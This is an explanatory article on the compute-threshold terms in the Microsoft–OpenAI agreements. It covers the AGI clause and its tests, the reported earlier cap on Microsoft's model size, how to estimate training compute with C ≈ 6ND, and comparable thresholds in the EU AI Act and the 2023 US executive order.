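# Compute thresholds in the Microsoft–OpenAI contract and in public law

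## The partnership, the AGI clause and training compute

Microsoft has financed OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, since 2019 in return for rights to its technology. On 28 October 2025 the two companies announced new terms, including one on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter describes as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". If Microsoft uses OpenAI's intellectual property (IP) to develop AGI before AGI is declared to exist, its models "will be subject to compute thresholds". Both companies posted the same sentence on their websites (OpenAI, 2025; Microsoft, 2025).

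A compute threshold is an amount of computation at which a rule starts or stops applying. Legislators and regulators already used such thresholds to decide which AI models to examine. They are unusual in commercial contracts, and it is even more unusual for the rule to apply to one partner's own work towards AGI. An earlier version of the contract reportedly went further and capped the size of any model Microsoft could train.

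The October 2025 condition applies only before a declaration of AGI, so its purpose depends on an older part of the agreement, the AGI clause. Under that clause, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology would change if OpenAI declared AGI.

### The partnership from 2019 to 2026

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit with AGI as its stated goal. The work turned out to need far more money than donations could supply, and in 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm and signed an investment agreement with Microsoft. According to Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, Microsoft invested $1 billion and provided computing infrastructure in exchange for access to OpenAI's technology.

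OpenAI gave its reasons in a post of 22 July 2019, which Willison (2026) quotes at length in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. Selling a product would have covered the costs but changed the organisation's focus, so OpenAI would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Microsoft was therefore buying into what OpenAI made on the way to AGI, and OpenAI kept AGI for itself. The Information later reported that Microsoft had access through 2030 unless OpenAI's board decided that its AI had reached AGI, in which case the board could cut Microsoft off. Microsoft's executives had few reservations about this in 2019, when people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy.

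The companies revised the agreement in 2023 but did not publish the revision. Outsiders know about it through reporters, who learned, among other things, that it added a new financial test for AGI.

By 2025 Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Fortune (2025) described the talks with Microsoft, which lasted nearly a year, as the main obstacle to that plan. The October 2025 agreement removed that obstacle and left Microsoft with a stake of about 27 percent, worth roughly $135 billion. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. Microsoft could also now pursue AGI alone or with other partners.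 The sentence on compute thresholds comes directly after that permission in the announcement and seems to qualify it.

Four months later OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, including Amazon. In a joint statement on 27 February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said that the October terms still applied, including the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it (OpenAI, 2026). On 27 April 2026 OpenAI announced an amendment to those terms that made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and let OpenAI sell all its products through any cloud provider (OpenAI, 2026). The table compares the two announcements on the licence and the terms that had depended on AGI.

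| Term | October 2025 announcement | April 2026 announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusivity of that licence | Until AGI | None |
| Microsoft's rights to research IP (the confidential methods used to develop models) | Until an expert panel verifies AGI, or through 2030 if that comes first | No mention |
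| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap, whatever OpenAI's technical progress |
| Compute thresholds on Microsoft's models | Before a declaration of AGI | No mention |

### Three tests for AGI

A contract that turns on AGI needs some way of telling when AGI has arrived. Microsoft and OpenAI have tried at least three.

The 2019 contract became public in May 2026 as an exhibit in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over the future of OpenAI. According to the news item *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, the 36-page agreement defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The charter uses the same wording, but in the plural. Read strictly, the contract requires a single system that can do this, whereas a collection of specialized systems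 could satisfy the charter. When OpenAI announced Microsoft's investment in 2019, it described AGI differently, as a system that masters a field to the level of a world expert and masters more fields than any one human, which a machine could do in a laboratory without displacing anyone's work.

The contract's definition is hard to apply, though it sounds definite. Reuters asks whether anyone could measure a system's performance at economically valuable work without deploying it in the world, and what to conclude if legal or ethical worries slow its use. The value of many jobs is also hard to state. According to The Information, OpenAI's board would decide whether the definition had been met, and OpenAI stood to recover its technology if the board said yes.

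The 2023 agreement reportedly added a profit requirement to the definition of AGI. Citing documents that OpenAI had given to investors, The Information reported, in a passage Willison reproduces, that OpenAI would achieve AGI only once its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. Those profits came to about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this requirement as an addition to the older definition, so a system would have to both outperform humans at most valuable work and be able to generate those profits.

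Whether a profit figure is easier to check than a comparison with human workers depends on how the word "ability" is read. If the investors must actually have received their returns, the test can be checked from the accounts. The Decoder noted that OpenAI was losing money and expected no annual profit before 2029, so on this reading the test was years from being met. If a system need only be capable of earning that much, somebody has to forecast its earnings, and the parties must again argue about what the system can do. The reported wording favours the second reading, but without the contract itself, outsiders cannot tell whether other provisions narrowed it.

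In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI could no longer end Microsoft's rights on its own word, but the change did not settle what the experts should look for. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* points out that the companies disclosed neither the panel's members nor its criteria, and that the chief executives, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, made clear in a joint podcast that they shared no definition. Reuters quotes Altman as saying in late 2025 that "we built AGI" and that people hardly noticed. Nadella had said that the real benchmark would be a world economy growing at 10 percent. With views this far apart, the companies could disagree in good faith about whether a system was AGI.

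Microsoft and OpenAI also had reasons to disagree in bad faith. OpenAI was sending Microsoft about 20 percent of its revenue, according to Reuters, and a verified declaration of AGI would have ended both those payments and Microsoft's access to OpenAI's research methods.

The amendment of April 2026 removed most of this incentive. OpenAI's payments now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Willison inferred from this phrase that the AGI clause was dead, adding "as far as I can tell". Field drew the same conclusion more firmly in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead* and reported that the expert panel was gone too. The phrase strongly supports this conclusion for the payments, but the inference is weaker for the other terms, because the phrase qualifies only the payments and the companies did not mention the panel. Even so, now that the payments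 and the exclusive licence no longer depend on AGI, the only announced terms that still could are Microsoft's rights to research IP and the compute thresholds.

Reuters contrasts the AGI clause with contracts in other industries that also depend on uncertain events. Catastrophe bonds, through which insurers pass on the risk of hurricanes and other disasters, once had opaque terms, and one dispute over a 2008 hurricane lasted five years. Issuers have since moved to triggers such as the wind speed at a named place. Buyers of biotech companies promise further payments if the US drug regulator approves a treatment by a set date. A compute threshold is similar to a wind-speed trigger in that both sides can in principle calculate it. Its obvious weakness as a substitute for a test of AGI is that it measures the computation used to train a model, while the parties care about what the model can do.

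### Operations and operations per second

The AI models at issue here are very large sets of numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters little by little as the model processes data. Nearly all of this work is arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part, which computers store in a format called floating point. One addition or multiplication of two such numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model.

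FLOP/s means floating-point operations per second and measures the speed of a chip or a cluster of chips. FLOP and FLOP/s differ as kilometres differ from kilometres per hour, and writing "FLOPs" or "FLOPS" for either one has caused much confusion.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) works through the conversion from chip speed to total operations for Nvidia's A100, a chip widely used for training. Its rated speed is 312 trillion operations per second, and a week has 604,800 seconds, so one A100 at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Seven A100s, with seven times the combined speed, would perform the same number in a day.

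The unit of a compute limit determines what a contract or law restricts. A limit in FLOP/s caps the speed of the machine, so a developer can comply and still train an enormous model by running the machine for longer. A limit in FLOP prevents this by capping the total number of operations in the training run. The US executive order on AI of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, contained thresholds of both kinds. Developers had to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a separate reporting duty applied to computing clusters above a certain speed. As Heim and Koessler note, the duty for clusters applied to possessing the hardware, even if its owner used it only to run finished models.

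### Estimating the compute of a training run

For language models there is a short formula that gives a good first estimate of training compute:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data.

The 6 is the number of operations that training performs per parameter for each token. Two come from the forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction by multiplying each parameter by an incoming value and adding the product to a running sum. The other four come from the backward pass, which works out how each parameter contributed to the error in the prediction. This takes two calculations, each about the same size as the forward pass. One carries the error back to the previous layer, and the other works out how to change the current layer's parameters. The formula leaves out some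 smaller amounts of computation, such as the work of comparing tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text.

Take a model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data:

C ≈ 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

At the A100's rated speed, this is about 95,000 chip-weeks, or ten weeks for 9,500 chips. Real clusters fall well short of their rated speed, so the run would take longer, but the formula would give the same number of operations.

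A model half the size trained on twice as many tokens needs the same amount of compute, so a limit on training compute is equivalent to a limit on model size only if the amount of data is also fixed.

### The parts of a compute threshold

"10²⁵ FLOP" is not yet a rule. Anyone who wants to know what a compute threshold requires, in a statute or in a contract, has to find five things:

1. What the rule counts. It may count operations or operations per second, and it may take in the main training run alone or also post-training, the further training that comes after it.
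2. The number. It may be fixed, or it may move. Heim and Koessler put the growth of training compute at about four times a year, and at that pace a number ten times above the largest current run lasts some 20 months.
3. Whom the rule covers, and for which models.
4. What follows from crossing the threshold. If the rule forbids crossing, the threshold is a compute cap. Otherwise crossing may bring a duty to notify somebody, to test the model or to pay.
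5. Who checks, and with what access to the developer's records.

The European Union's AI Act specifies each of these. It counts the operations used in training, sets the threshold at 10²⁵ and covers providers of general-purpose models. The law presumes that a model above the threshold poses "systemic risk", and its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission checks compliance. The 200-billion-parameter model in the example would fall under these duties. Microsoft and OpenAI's October 2025 announcement identified whose models their thresholds would cover, but did not specify the number, the unit, the consequences of crossing them or who would check.

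## The earlier cap on the size of Microsoft's models

According to press reports, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI before October 2025 barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI and from training a model above a certain size. The evidence for the AGI ban is good, since the head of Microsoft AI has described it repeatedly and the companies' announcement implies it. The evidence for the size cap is a single article in Fortune.

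### The report of a cap

On 6 November 2025 Microsoft announced a new team to work on "superintelligence", AI more capable than any human. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported the same day, in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*, that the old agreement had barred Microsoft from doing its own AGI research and had "even capped how large a model Microsoft could train". Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft AI, told them: "For a company of our scale, that’s a big limitation."

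Suleyman's remark comes directly after the description of the cap, so he was probably talking about the cap. But Goldman and Kahn do not print the question they asked him, and he may have meant the restrictions as a whole. When other outlets quoted him over the following months, he talked about the ban on AGI and did not mention a cap.

Later coverage repeated the cap without adding a second source. *Microsoft AI chief says company was "set free" from OpenAI* (2026), based on a June 2026 interview with Suleyman, describes a threshold in the same unit and credits Fortune and Axios for reporting that a revised deal had lifted the restrictions. Of those restrictions, however, Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* covers only the ban on AGI. Microsoft and OpenAI did not mention an earlier cap when they announced their new terms.

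One report by two named journalists, who had interviewed the executive working under the cap, is fair evidence that some limit existed but weaker evidence of what it applied to. Goldman and Kahn give the unit as "FLOPS", which they explain as the number of calculations a model performs per second. They then call this a rough approximation of the cumulative computing power used in training, which mixes a speed with a total.

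The cap may therefore have limited either the total operations in a training run or the speed of the cluster. A limit on total operations fits the article better, because the article describes a restriction on the model and refers to cumulative computing power.

### The missing number and date

No known report gives the size of the cap or the date it was set, though the evidence narrows the date. According to Goldman and Kahn, the limits were already in place when Suleyman arrived in March 2024. By then Microsoft and OpenAI had made three major deals, which GeekWire, after going through more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit, dates to July 2019, March 2021 and January 2023. The companies kept the 2021 deal, worth up to $2 billion, out of public view for almost two years. An unsigned dossier on the case, *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*, reports, citing a court order, that a "Joint Development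 and Collaboration Agreement" accompanied each investment. The cap could have been added in any of these agreements, or in an amendment between them.

The date matters because a fixed cap becomes more restrictive as training runs grow. Heim and Koessler put that growth at about fourfold a year. If the parties had set the cap at the size of the largest training run in January 2023 and never changed it, by October 2025 it would have been some 45 times smaller than the largest run (4 raised to the power 2.75), keeping Microsoft well behind the leading developers. A cap set the same way in July 2019 would have been about 6,000 times smaller, shutting Microsoft out of modern language models almost entirely. Neither figure applies if the contract raised the cap over time.

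Press coverage of the trial in Musk's lawsuit has not shown which agreement, if any, contained the cap. The 2019 contract is a public exhibit, but *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* quotes only its definition of AGI. Anyone can search that contract for a cap, and if it has none, the cap could still be in the 2021 or 2023 agreement. GeekWire's account of Nadella's May 2026 testimony about the partnership does not mention a cap, and neither does its earlier review of the documents. This is weak evidence against a cap, because GeekWire describes those documents as a partial record that Musk's side selected to support his claims.

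### The scope of the ban on AGI

While Microsoft and OpenAI were still negotiating, people familiar with the matter told The Wall Street Journal that Microsoft could not develop its own AGI until 2030, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were due to expire the same year, so the ban would have lasted as long as the licence.

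Suleyman later confirmed much of this. According to Telecomlive's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman*, he told Business Insider that the ban ran until 2030 and had left Microsoft to work on smaller models and adapt OpenAI's models for particular uses. VentureBeat quotes him telling Bloomberg in December 2025 that until a few weeks earlier Microsoft was "not allowed — by contract — to pursue artificial general intelligence or superintelligence independently".

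WIRED reported a narrower ban, on pursuing AGI with OpenAI's IP. That would have let a new Microsoft team with its own methods, data and chips work towards AGI without using OpenAI's technology. The ban reported by The Wall Street Journal would have prohibited even that.

Microsoft would have found it difficult to avoid drawing on OpenAI's technology, because it had a licence to that technology and its engineers could not easily set aside what they had learned from it. The Decoder says that Suleyman's team tried to replicate OpenAI's models, and that Suleyman complained to Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, that OpenAI was not sharing what the contract required. Even the narrower ban would probably have covered the replication work if its goal was AGI.

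The available evidence favours the broader ban. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that Microsoft could "now" pursue AGI independently. If the old ban had covered only work with OpenAI's IP, Microsoft would already have had this freedom. Suleyman has a motive to stress the ban, because it excuses Microsoft's late start, but OpenAI had no such motive and published the same sentence. The newspaper and the magazine may each have learned of a different clause in the same agreement.

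### A cap as a non-compete term

A non-compete term is a promise not to compete with the other party in some activity, usually for a limited time. The ban on AGI fits this description because Microsoft received OpenAI's technology and in return stayed out of OpenAI's central project. A compute cap is a non-compete term that defines the forbidden activity by the amount of computation it takes. Competition law limits such promises between companies.

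OpenAI had good reason to want such a promise, because Microsoft held a licence to its models and ran the data centres that trained them, and by March 2023 the two companies were selling to the same business customers, according to The Decoder. OpenAI set a milder condition for some of its other investors. In a court declaration that *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722* summarizes, Sam Altman stated that OpenAI had told certain investors in the October 2024 funding round that they would lose their continuing access to confidential information if they made "non-passive investments" in competitors. Those investors could still back a rival if they accepted the loss. No report suggests that Microsoft could escape the ban or the cap by accepting a similar loss.

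Neither company has explained why the contract would need a cap on model size as well as a ban on pursuing AGI. The most likely reason is that it is hard to prove what a company is pursuing. If Microsoft trained a large language model and OpenAI objected that this was AGI research, Microsoft could reply that it was building a better assistant for its office software. The data, chips and training method could be identical in both cases, so OpenAI would have to prove what Microsoft's managers intended, probably from internal emails and plans that it had no right to see.

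Waiting until a Microsoft model clearly met a definition of AGI would not help OpenAI much either, because the competitor it feared would already exist. The 2023 profit test was also unsuitable. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's board would apply it by a method that Microsoft had to approve. The parties designed the test for OpenAI's systems and its debts to investors, and it is hard to see how anyone would apply it to a model that Microsoft had built for itself.

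A limit on operations avoids these difficulties. Microsoft can estimate the compute of a training run before it starts, and OpenAI can check the estimate against the number of chips and the length of the run if it can see the records. The cap could also have protected Microsoft by letting its engineers train smaller models without a dispute over their purpose, but only if the contract permitted everything below the cap. Goldman and Kahn present the cap as an addition to the ban. If they are right, a small training run aimed at AGI could still have been a breach.

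A compute limit serves its purpose only to the extent that compute predicts ability. Suleyman's own division, Microsoft AI, thinks the connection is strong: "Intelligence is now a function of compute" (keynote transcript, *Microsoft Build 2026*, 2026). But better methods weaken it. *Microsoft's AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI's* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Suleyman told staff in October 2026 that Microsoft had used a quarter of the computing power of OpenAI's flagship to train a model that outperformed it. A cap at half the compute of OpenAI's model would have allowed Microsoft to build that model.

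A cap can also forbid large models that are clearly not steps towards AGI, such as one for transcribing speech or designing materials. This may seldom matter in practice, because small, specialized projects rarely need the largest training runs. Suleyman told VentureBeat that ten people had built Microsoft's speech model and that fewer than ten worked on its image generator.

The objection is much stronger for general language models. Microsoft could want a large one to run Copilot, its AI assistant, without depending on OpenAI. A low enough cap would stop that project even if Microsoft had no interest in AGI. The cap would then protect OpenAI's ordinary business as well as its lead towards AGI, and OpenAI may have seen that as an advantage. For Microsoft, it meant continued dependence on a supplier, which already worried Nadella. In an April 2022 email described by GeekWire, he wrote that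 he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had chosen Microsoft's software for its personal computers, and Microsoft later became the more powerful company.

### Microsoft's own models under the restrictions

Microsoft did train its own models in these years. The best known are the Phi family of small language models. According to The Decoder, Microsoft began developing these cheaper alternatives after the failure of Arrakis, an OpenAI model that was supposed to make products such as Bing's chatbot cheaper to run. On this account, Microsoft made the Phi models small to save money, and the contractual cap would not be needed to explain their size.

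Microsoft released a more ambitious language model, MAI-1-preview, for testing in August 2025. GeekWire reports that the companies signed a memorandum of understanding on 11 September and closed the deal on 28 October, so the restrictions were still in place at the release, whichever of those dates ended them. Microsoft reportedly trained the model on about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

If Microsoft kept to the contract, the cap was at least as high as the compute of the largest model it trained while the cap applied. The Phi models therefore imply only a very low minimum for the cap, and MAI-1-preview implies a higher one. Calculating that minimum requires the length of the training run and the speed actually reached, as well as the number of chips. If the cap instead limited the cluster's rated speed, the number of chips and their rating would be enough. An H100 is rated at roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s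 for the arithmetic common in training, so the 15,000 used for MAI-1-preview come to about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, and the cap would have had to be at least that high. Both inferences assume that OpenAI did not grant an exception.

This record can't establish an upper limit for the cap, because Microsoft's models may have been far smaller than the cap allowed for other reasons. One was a shortage of chips. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that Microsoft could not build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, and had to divert scarce computing resources from its own AI teams. Another was a lack of expertise that predated the partnership. In June 2019 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote to Nadella and Bill Gates that he had become "very, very worried" when he examined how far Microsoft trailed Google in training models. GeekWire quotes the email as part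 of the case for investing in OpenAI. According to Nadella's deposition, Gates would have preferred Microsoft to develop its own AI.

Microsoft's output after October 2025 also makes it hard to blame the cap alone. Suleyman told Axios in November 2025 that his team would need "a good year or two" to produce frontier models, meaning ones that match the best in the world. Its first releases, in April 2026, were specialized systems for transcription, speech and images. He told VentureBeat at that point that Microsoft was still planning how to assemble large enough clusters over the next two to four years. The model that he said had outperformed OpenAI's came about a year after the restrictions ended. If the cap was binding, it could explain that delay, since Microsoft would have had little reason to assemble a large cluster that it could not fully use. The chip shortage that Nadella described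 could also explain it.

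## The October 2025 condition on using OpenAI's methods

The October 2025 agreement replaced the general ban on pursuing AGI with the narrower condition on models that Microsoft builds with OpenAI's IP. In their joint announcement, Microsoft and OpenAI described the compute thresholds for these models as "significantly larger than the size of systems used to train leading models today". The companies have published nothing else about the thresholds.

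The announcement summarizes a contract that neither company has made public. The announcement's exact wording still deserves attention, because both companies approved it and Microsoft (2025) furnished it to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock-market regulator, as an exhibit to a report on its quarterly results. A company that misleads investors in such a document risks a lawsuit, so Microsoft's lawyers had good reason to check that the summary was accurate, though not that it was complete.

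### The parts of the condition

The thresholds apply only if Microsoft is building the model with OpenAI's IP to develop AGI, and no one has yet declared AGI. If any of these conditions is not met, the announcement does not limit the model's size.

The condition is therefore separate from the freedom to pursue AGI "alone or in partnership with third parties". Microsoft could train at any scale if it relied on its own research, and had to accept the thresholds only if it used what OpenAI had learned. The companies did not explain how the condition applies to joint projects. If Microsoft contributed OpenAI's methods and a partner trained the model on the partner's chips, OpenAI would presumably want the thresholds to apply, since Microsoft could otherwise avoid them by outsourcing the training. However, the announcement refers only to "the models".

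"To develop AGI" can describe either a result or an aim. If it describes a result, the thresholds apply only to a model that really is AGI, and somebody would have to establish this before anyone had declared it. A limit on training compute would also come too late, because developers can test a finished model only after spending the compute. Reading it as an aim is easier to apply, because the parties can infer an aim in advance from budgets, plans and public statements. Microsoft made its aim clear for at least one team when it announced its superintelligence group in November 2025.

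The announcement is also ambiguous about when the thresholds stop applying. Elsewhere in it, the companies distinguish a declaration of AGI, which OpenAI makes, from its verification by the expert panel. Microsoft's rights to research IP were to last until verification, but the thresholds apply only "prior to AGI being declared". Read literally, the thresholds would stop applying as soon as OpenAI made its declaration, and Microsoft could use OpenAI's methods at any scale while the panel deliberated. Ars Technica's *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement* describes the panel as making the declaration, which would remove this gap. The contract may work that way, though the announcement describes it differently.

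OpenAI could also prolong the thresholds by not declaring AGI when it had a system that arguably qualified. The announced procedure covers declarations by OpenAI, and the companies describe no way for Microsoft to declare that one of its own models is AGI. Under the October terms, delaying a declaration would have been expensive for OpenAI, because its revenue-share payments to Microsoft also continued until the panel verified AGI.

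### Research and non-research IP

The condition refers to "OpenAI's IP" without qualification, so it appears to cover everything Microsoft licenses from OpenAI. The announcement divides this IP into research IP and everything else, and Microsoft's rights to the two were to end at different times.

| OpenAI's technology | Classification | End of Microsoft's rights under the October 2025 terms |
|---|---|---|
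| Confidential methods for developing models and systems | Research IP | Verification of AGI or the end of 2030, whichever came first |
| Models meant only for internal use or research | Research IP | Verification of AGI or the end of 2030, whichever came first |
| Model architecture and weights, inference code, fine-tuning code | Non-research IP | No separate date; rights to models and products ran through 2032 |
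| Data-centre hardware and software | Non-research IP | No date announced |
| Code and data for the main training run | Not stated | Depends on the classification |

A model's architecture is the design of its network, and its weights are the values of its parameters after training. Inference code runs the finished model, and fine-tuning code trains it further for a particular use. With these four things Microsoft can run and adapt an OpenAI model, but to repeat the process that produced it, Microsoft also needs to know how OpenAI selects and mixes its data, which settings keep a large training run stable, and many other confidential details. Research IP is the more useful kind for building the next model, and Microsoft was to lose it first.

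The boundary between research IP and other IP is hard to draw, and Lockwood, who summarized the deal on his website, found the terms unclear. For example, the companies count internal models as research IP but exclude model weights, even though internal models have weights too. They introduce the list of exclusions with the words "Beyond that", which suggests that internal models are an exception and that their weights do count as research IP. If so, Microsoft's rights to a model would expire no later than the end of 2030 if OpenAI kept it for internal research, but would last through 2032 if OpenAI released it.

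The thresholds have no announced end date, so without a declaration of AGI they could outlast Microsoft's rights to research IP and continue to restrict its use of OpenAI's weights and fine-tuning code, probably until 2032. Microsoft's *Earnings Call Transcript* from the day after the announcement does give a date for the exclusive licence and the revenue share, which would continue "until AGI or through 2030". The published announcement had tied both only to AGI.

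### A ceiling, a floor or a trigger

Journalists disagreed about what the thresholds require. Ars Technica wrote that Microsoft's models "must exceed compute thresholds", which would make the thresholds a floor. Tom's Hardware wrote that it sounded as though Microsoft would have to throttle its work deliberately, which would make them a ceiling. The Decoder called them "strict", which also suggests a ceiling.

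The summaries also differ on the scope of the condition. Tom's Hardware left out the use of OpenAI's IP and applied the thresholds whenever Microsoft develops AGI first, which would restrict Microsoft's independent research. The Decoder left out the purpose of developing AGI and applied them to any use of OpenAI's technology before AGI is declared, which would restrict Copilot. These outlets were all summarizing the same announcement, so their disagreement is about its wording and adds no evidence about the contract.

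If the thresholds were a floor, Microsoft could use OpenAI's methods to pursue AGI only in models trained on a larger scale than any in existence. Such a rule would leave Microsoft free to build the largest models, which are the most likely to beat OpenAI to AGI, though it would stop Microsoft from using OpenAI's methods to make cheap models that undercut OpenAI's products. Microsoft would also have had to outspend every other developer before it could use methods it had already paid for, and it is hard to see why it would have agreed to that. The floor reading probably comes from misreading "significantly larger", which describes the thresholds, not Microsoft's models.

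The announcement makes much more sense if the thresholds are a ceiling. People usually say that something is "subject to" a number when the number limits it. The second half of the sentence also makes sense as reassurance to Microsoft's investors that the limit is well above anything trained so far. If the thresholds were a floor, the same words would have meant that Microsoft had accepted a very expensive obligation.

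The rest of the agreement supports this reading. Before a declaration of AGI, Microsoft would have OpenAI's research methods but could not use them at unlimited scale. After verification, the limit would no longer apply, but Microsoft would also have lost its right to the methods. Microsoft would therefore never be entitled to use the methods at unlimited scale, except during any gap between declaration and verification. OpenAI would want this arrangement if it feared that Microsoft might use OpenAI's research to overtake it. The reported cap on Microsoft's earlier models, if it existed, was a compute limit with the same purpose.

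The word "thresholds" is the best evidence against a ceiling, since drafters who wanted one could have written "cap" or "limit". In AI regulation, crossing a compute threshold usually brings new duties and does not break the law. If Microsoft crossed one of its thresholds, it might likewise have to notify OpenAI, pay more, ask for consent or submit the model to a safety review. The plural suggests there may be several levels with different consequences.

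A safety review seems the least likely of these. The companies said that Microsoft's rights to models made after AGI would come with "appropriate safety guardrails". A safety duty for very large models before AGI would have been equally good publicity, so they had no obvious reason to describe it vaguely. Payment and consent are more plausible, since companies often keep such terms confidential. A consent requirement would also work much like a ceiling, because Microsoft could not exceed the threshold unless OpenAI agreed.

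The condition most likely limits the compute for models that Microsoft builds with OpenAI's IP, and OpenAI may be able to agree to raise that limit. The announcement could instead mean that crossing the threshold triggers some other duty.

### The implied size of the thresholds

It is unclear from the announcement whether the thresholds measure the size of a computing cluster or the total number of operations used to train a model. The companies compared the thresholds with "the size of systems used to train leading models". Systems used to train models are computers, so the phrase most naturally refers to the size of a cluster, which engineers measure in chips, FLOP/s or electrical power. But the companies also wrote that "the models" would be subject to the thresholds, and a model is easier to describe by its total training operations. In AI policy, "compute threshold" usually refers to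 that total.

Neither company has given a number, so any figure is an inference. For illustration, take a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips as the system behind a leading model of October 2025. At roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip, its rated speed is 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Suppose that the training run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds, and that the cluster reaches 40 percent of its rated speed:

10²⁰ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

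"Significantly larger" could mean various multiples of this. The table shows three and estimates when the largest training runs would reach each one, assuming training compute keeps growing fourfold a year, the rate Heim and Koessler reported.

| Multiple | Threshold as a cluster | Threshold as a total | Largest runs reach the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 300,000 H100s | 1.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP | August 2026 |
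| 10 | 1 million H100s | 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | June 2027 |
| 100 | 10 million H100s | 3.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP | February 2029 |

The companies would hardly have written "significantly" for a multiple below two, and they would probably have chosen a stronger word for a multiple of 100. A multiple between 3 and 10 seems a reasonable guess, but it is based only on how people ordinarily use the word.

Even the lowest threshold in the table was far above the compute Microsoft was using to train its own models at the time. Microsoft had trained MAI-1-preview on about 15,000 H100s, a twentieth of the 300,000 in the first row. On any plausible reading, a ceiling would not have restricted Microsoft when it signed. It would have begun to do so once Microsoft had built much larger clusters, and later still if Microsoft got more out of each operation than its rivals, as Suleyman told staff in October 2026 that it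 had.

If the largest training runs kept growing fourfold a year and Microsoft kept up with the leading developers, it would probably reach a fixed threshold well before its rights to research IP expired. At that rate, the largest run at the end of 2030 would be about 1,300 times the size of the largest in October 2025, and "significantly larger" implies a much smaller multiple. The contract could avoid this by raising the threshold each year, which is another possible explanation for the plural "thresholds".

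A ceiling on cluster size would restrict Microsoft less. The company could double its training compute and stay under the ceiling by running 300,000 H100s for 200 days instead of 100.

### Hard cases

The thresholds could apply even to a model that Microsoft trains from scratch with its own data, code and methods. The IP that Microsoft licenses includes OpenAI's designs for data-centre hardware and software. If Microsoft trained the model in a data centre that used some of those designs, it would literally be using OpenAI's IP to develop AGI. The companies are unlikely to have wanted this result, because the October agreement allows Microsoft to work independently and the thresholds should not apply to that work. A well-drafted contract would count only the IP that affects the model itself, but the published sentence has no such limit.

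Suppose Microsoft trains a model with its own code and data but follows a confidential OpenAI training method, such as a particular order for introducing different kinds of data. The thresholds should still apply, even if the finished model contains nothing made by OpenAI, because the method is a clear example of research IP and the condition would achieve little if it didn't cover such a model.

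The recipe becomes a difficult case if someone else, such as a university laboratory, publishes the same technique a year later. Microsoft could then say that it took the technique from the publication, as any other company could, and OpenAI would reply that Microsoft's engineers already knew it. Confidentiality agreements commonly exempt information that becomes public or that the recipient develops independently. If this contract has such exemptions, the condition would cover less research IP as other laboratories caught up.

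If Microsoft fine-tuned an OpenAI model, it would be using OpenAI's weights, so the IP test is easy to meet even though weights are not research IP. It is harder to decide whose compute to count. Fine-tuning might take one percent of the compute of the original run. If the threshold counts only Microsoft's share, Microsoft could build on OpenAI's largest models and stay far below it. If the threshold also counts the original run, Microsoft could exceed it by making small changes to a model that OpenAI had already trained above the threshold and licensed to Microsoft.

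Either method of counting produces an odd result for fine-tuned models, which suggests that the parties were thinking mainly of new models trained with OpenAI's methods. The purpose test would exclude most ordinary fine-tuning from the condition anyway. On its earnings call for the quarter to March 2026, Microsoft (2026) told investors that it was "innovating on OpenAI IP" to evaluate its products and lower their cost, and gave information retrieval in Copilot and reasoning in its Researcher tool as examples. This work uses OpenAI's IP, but few people would describe it as an attempt to develop AGI.

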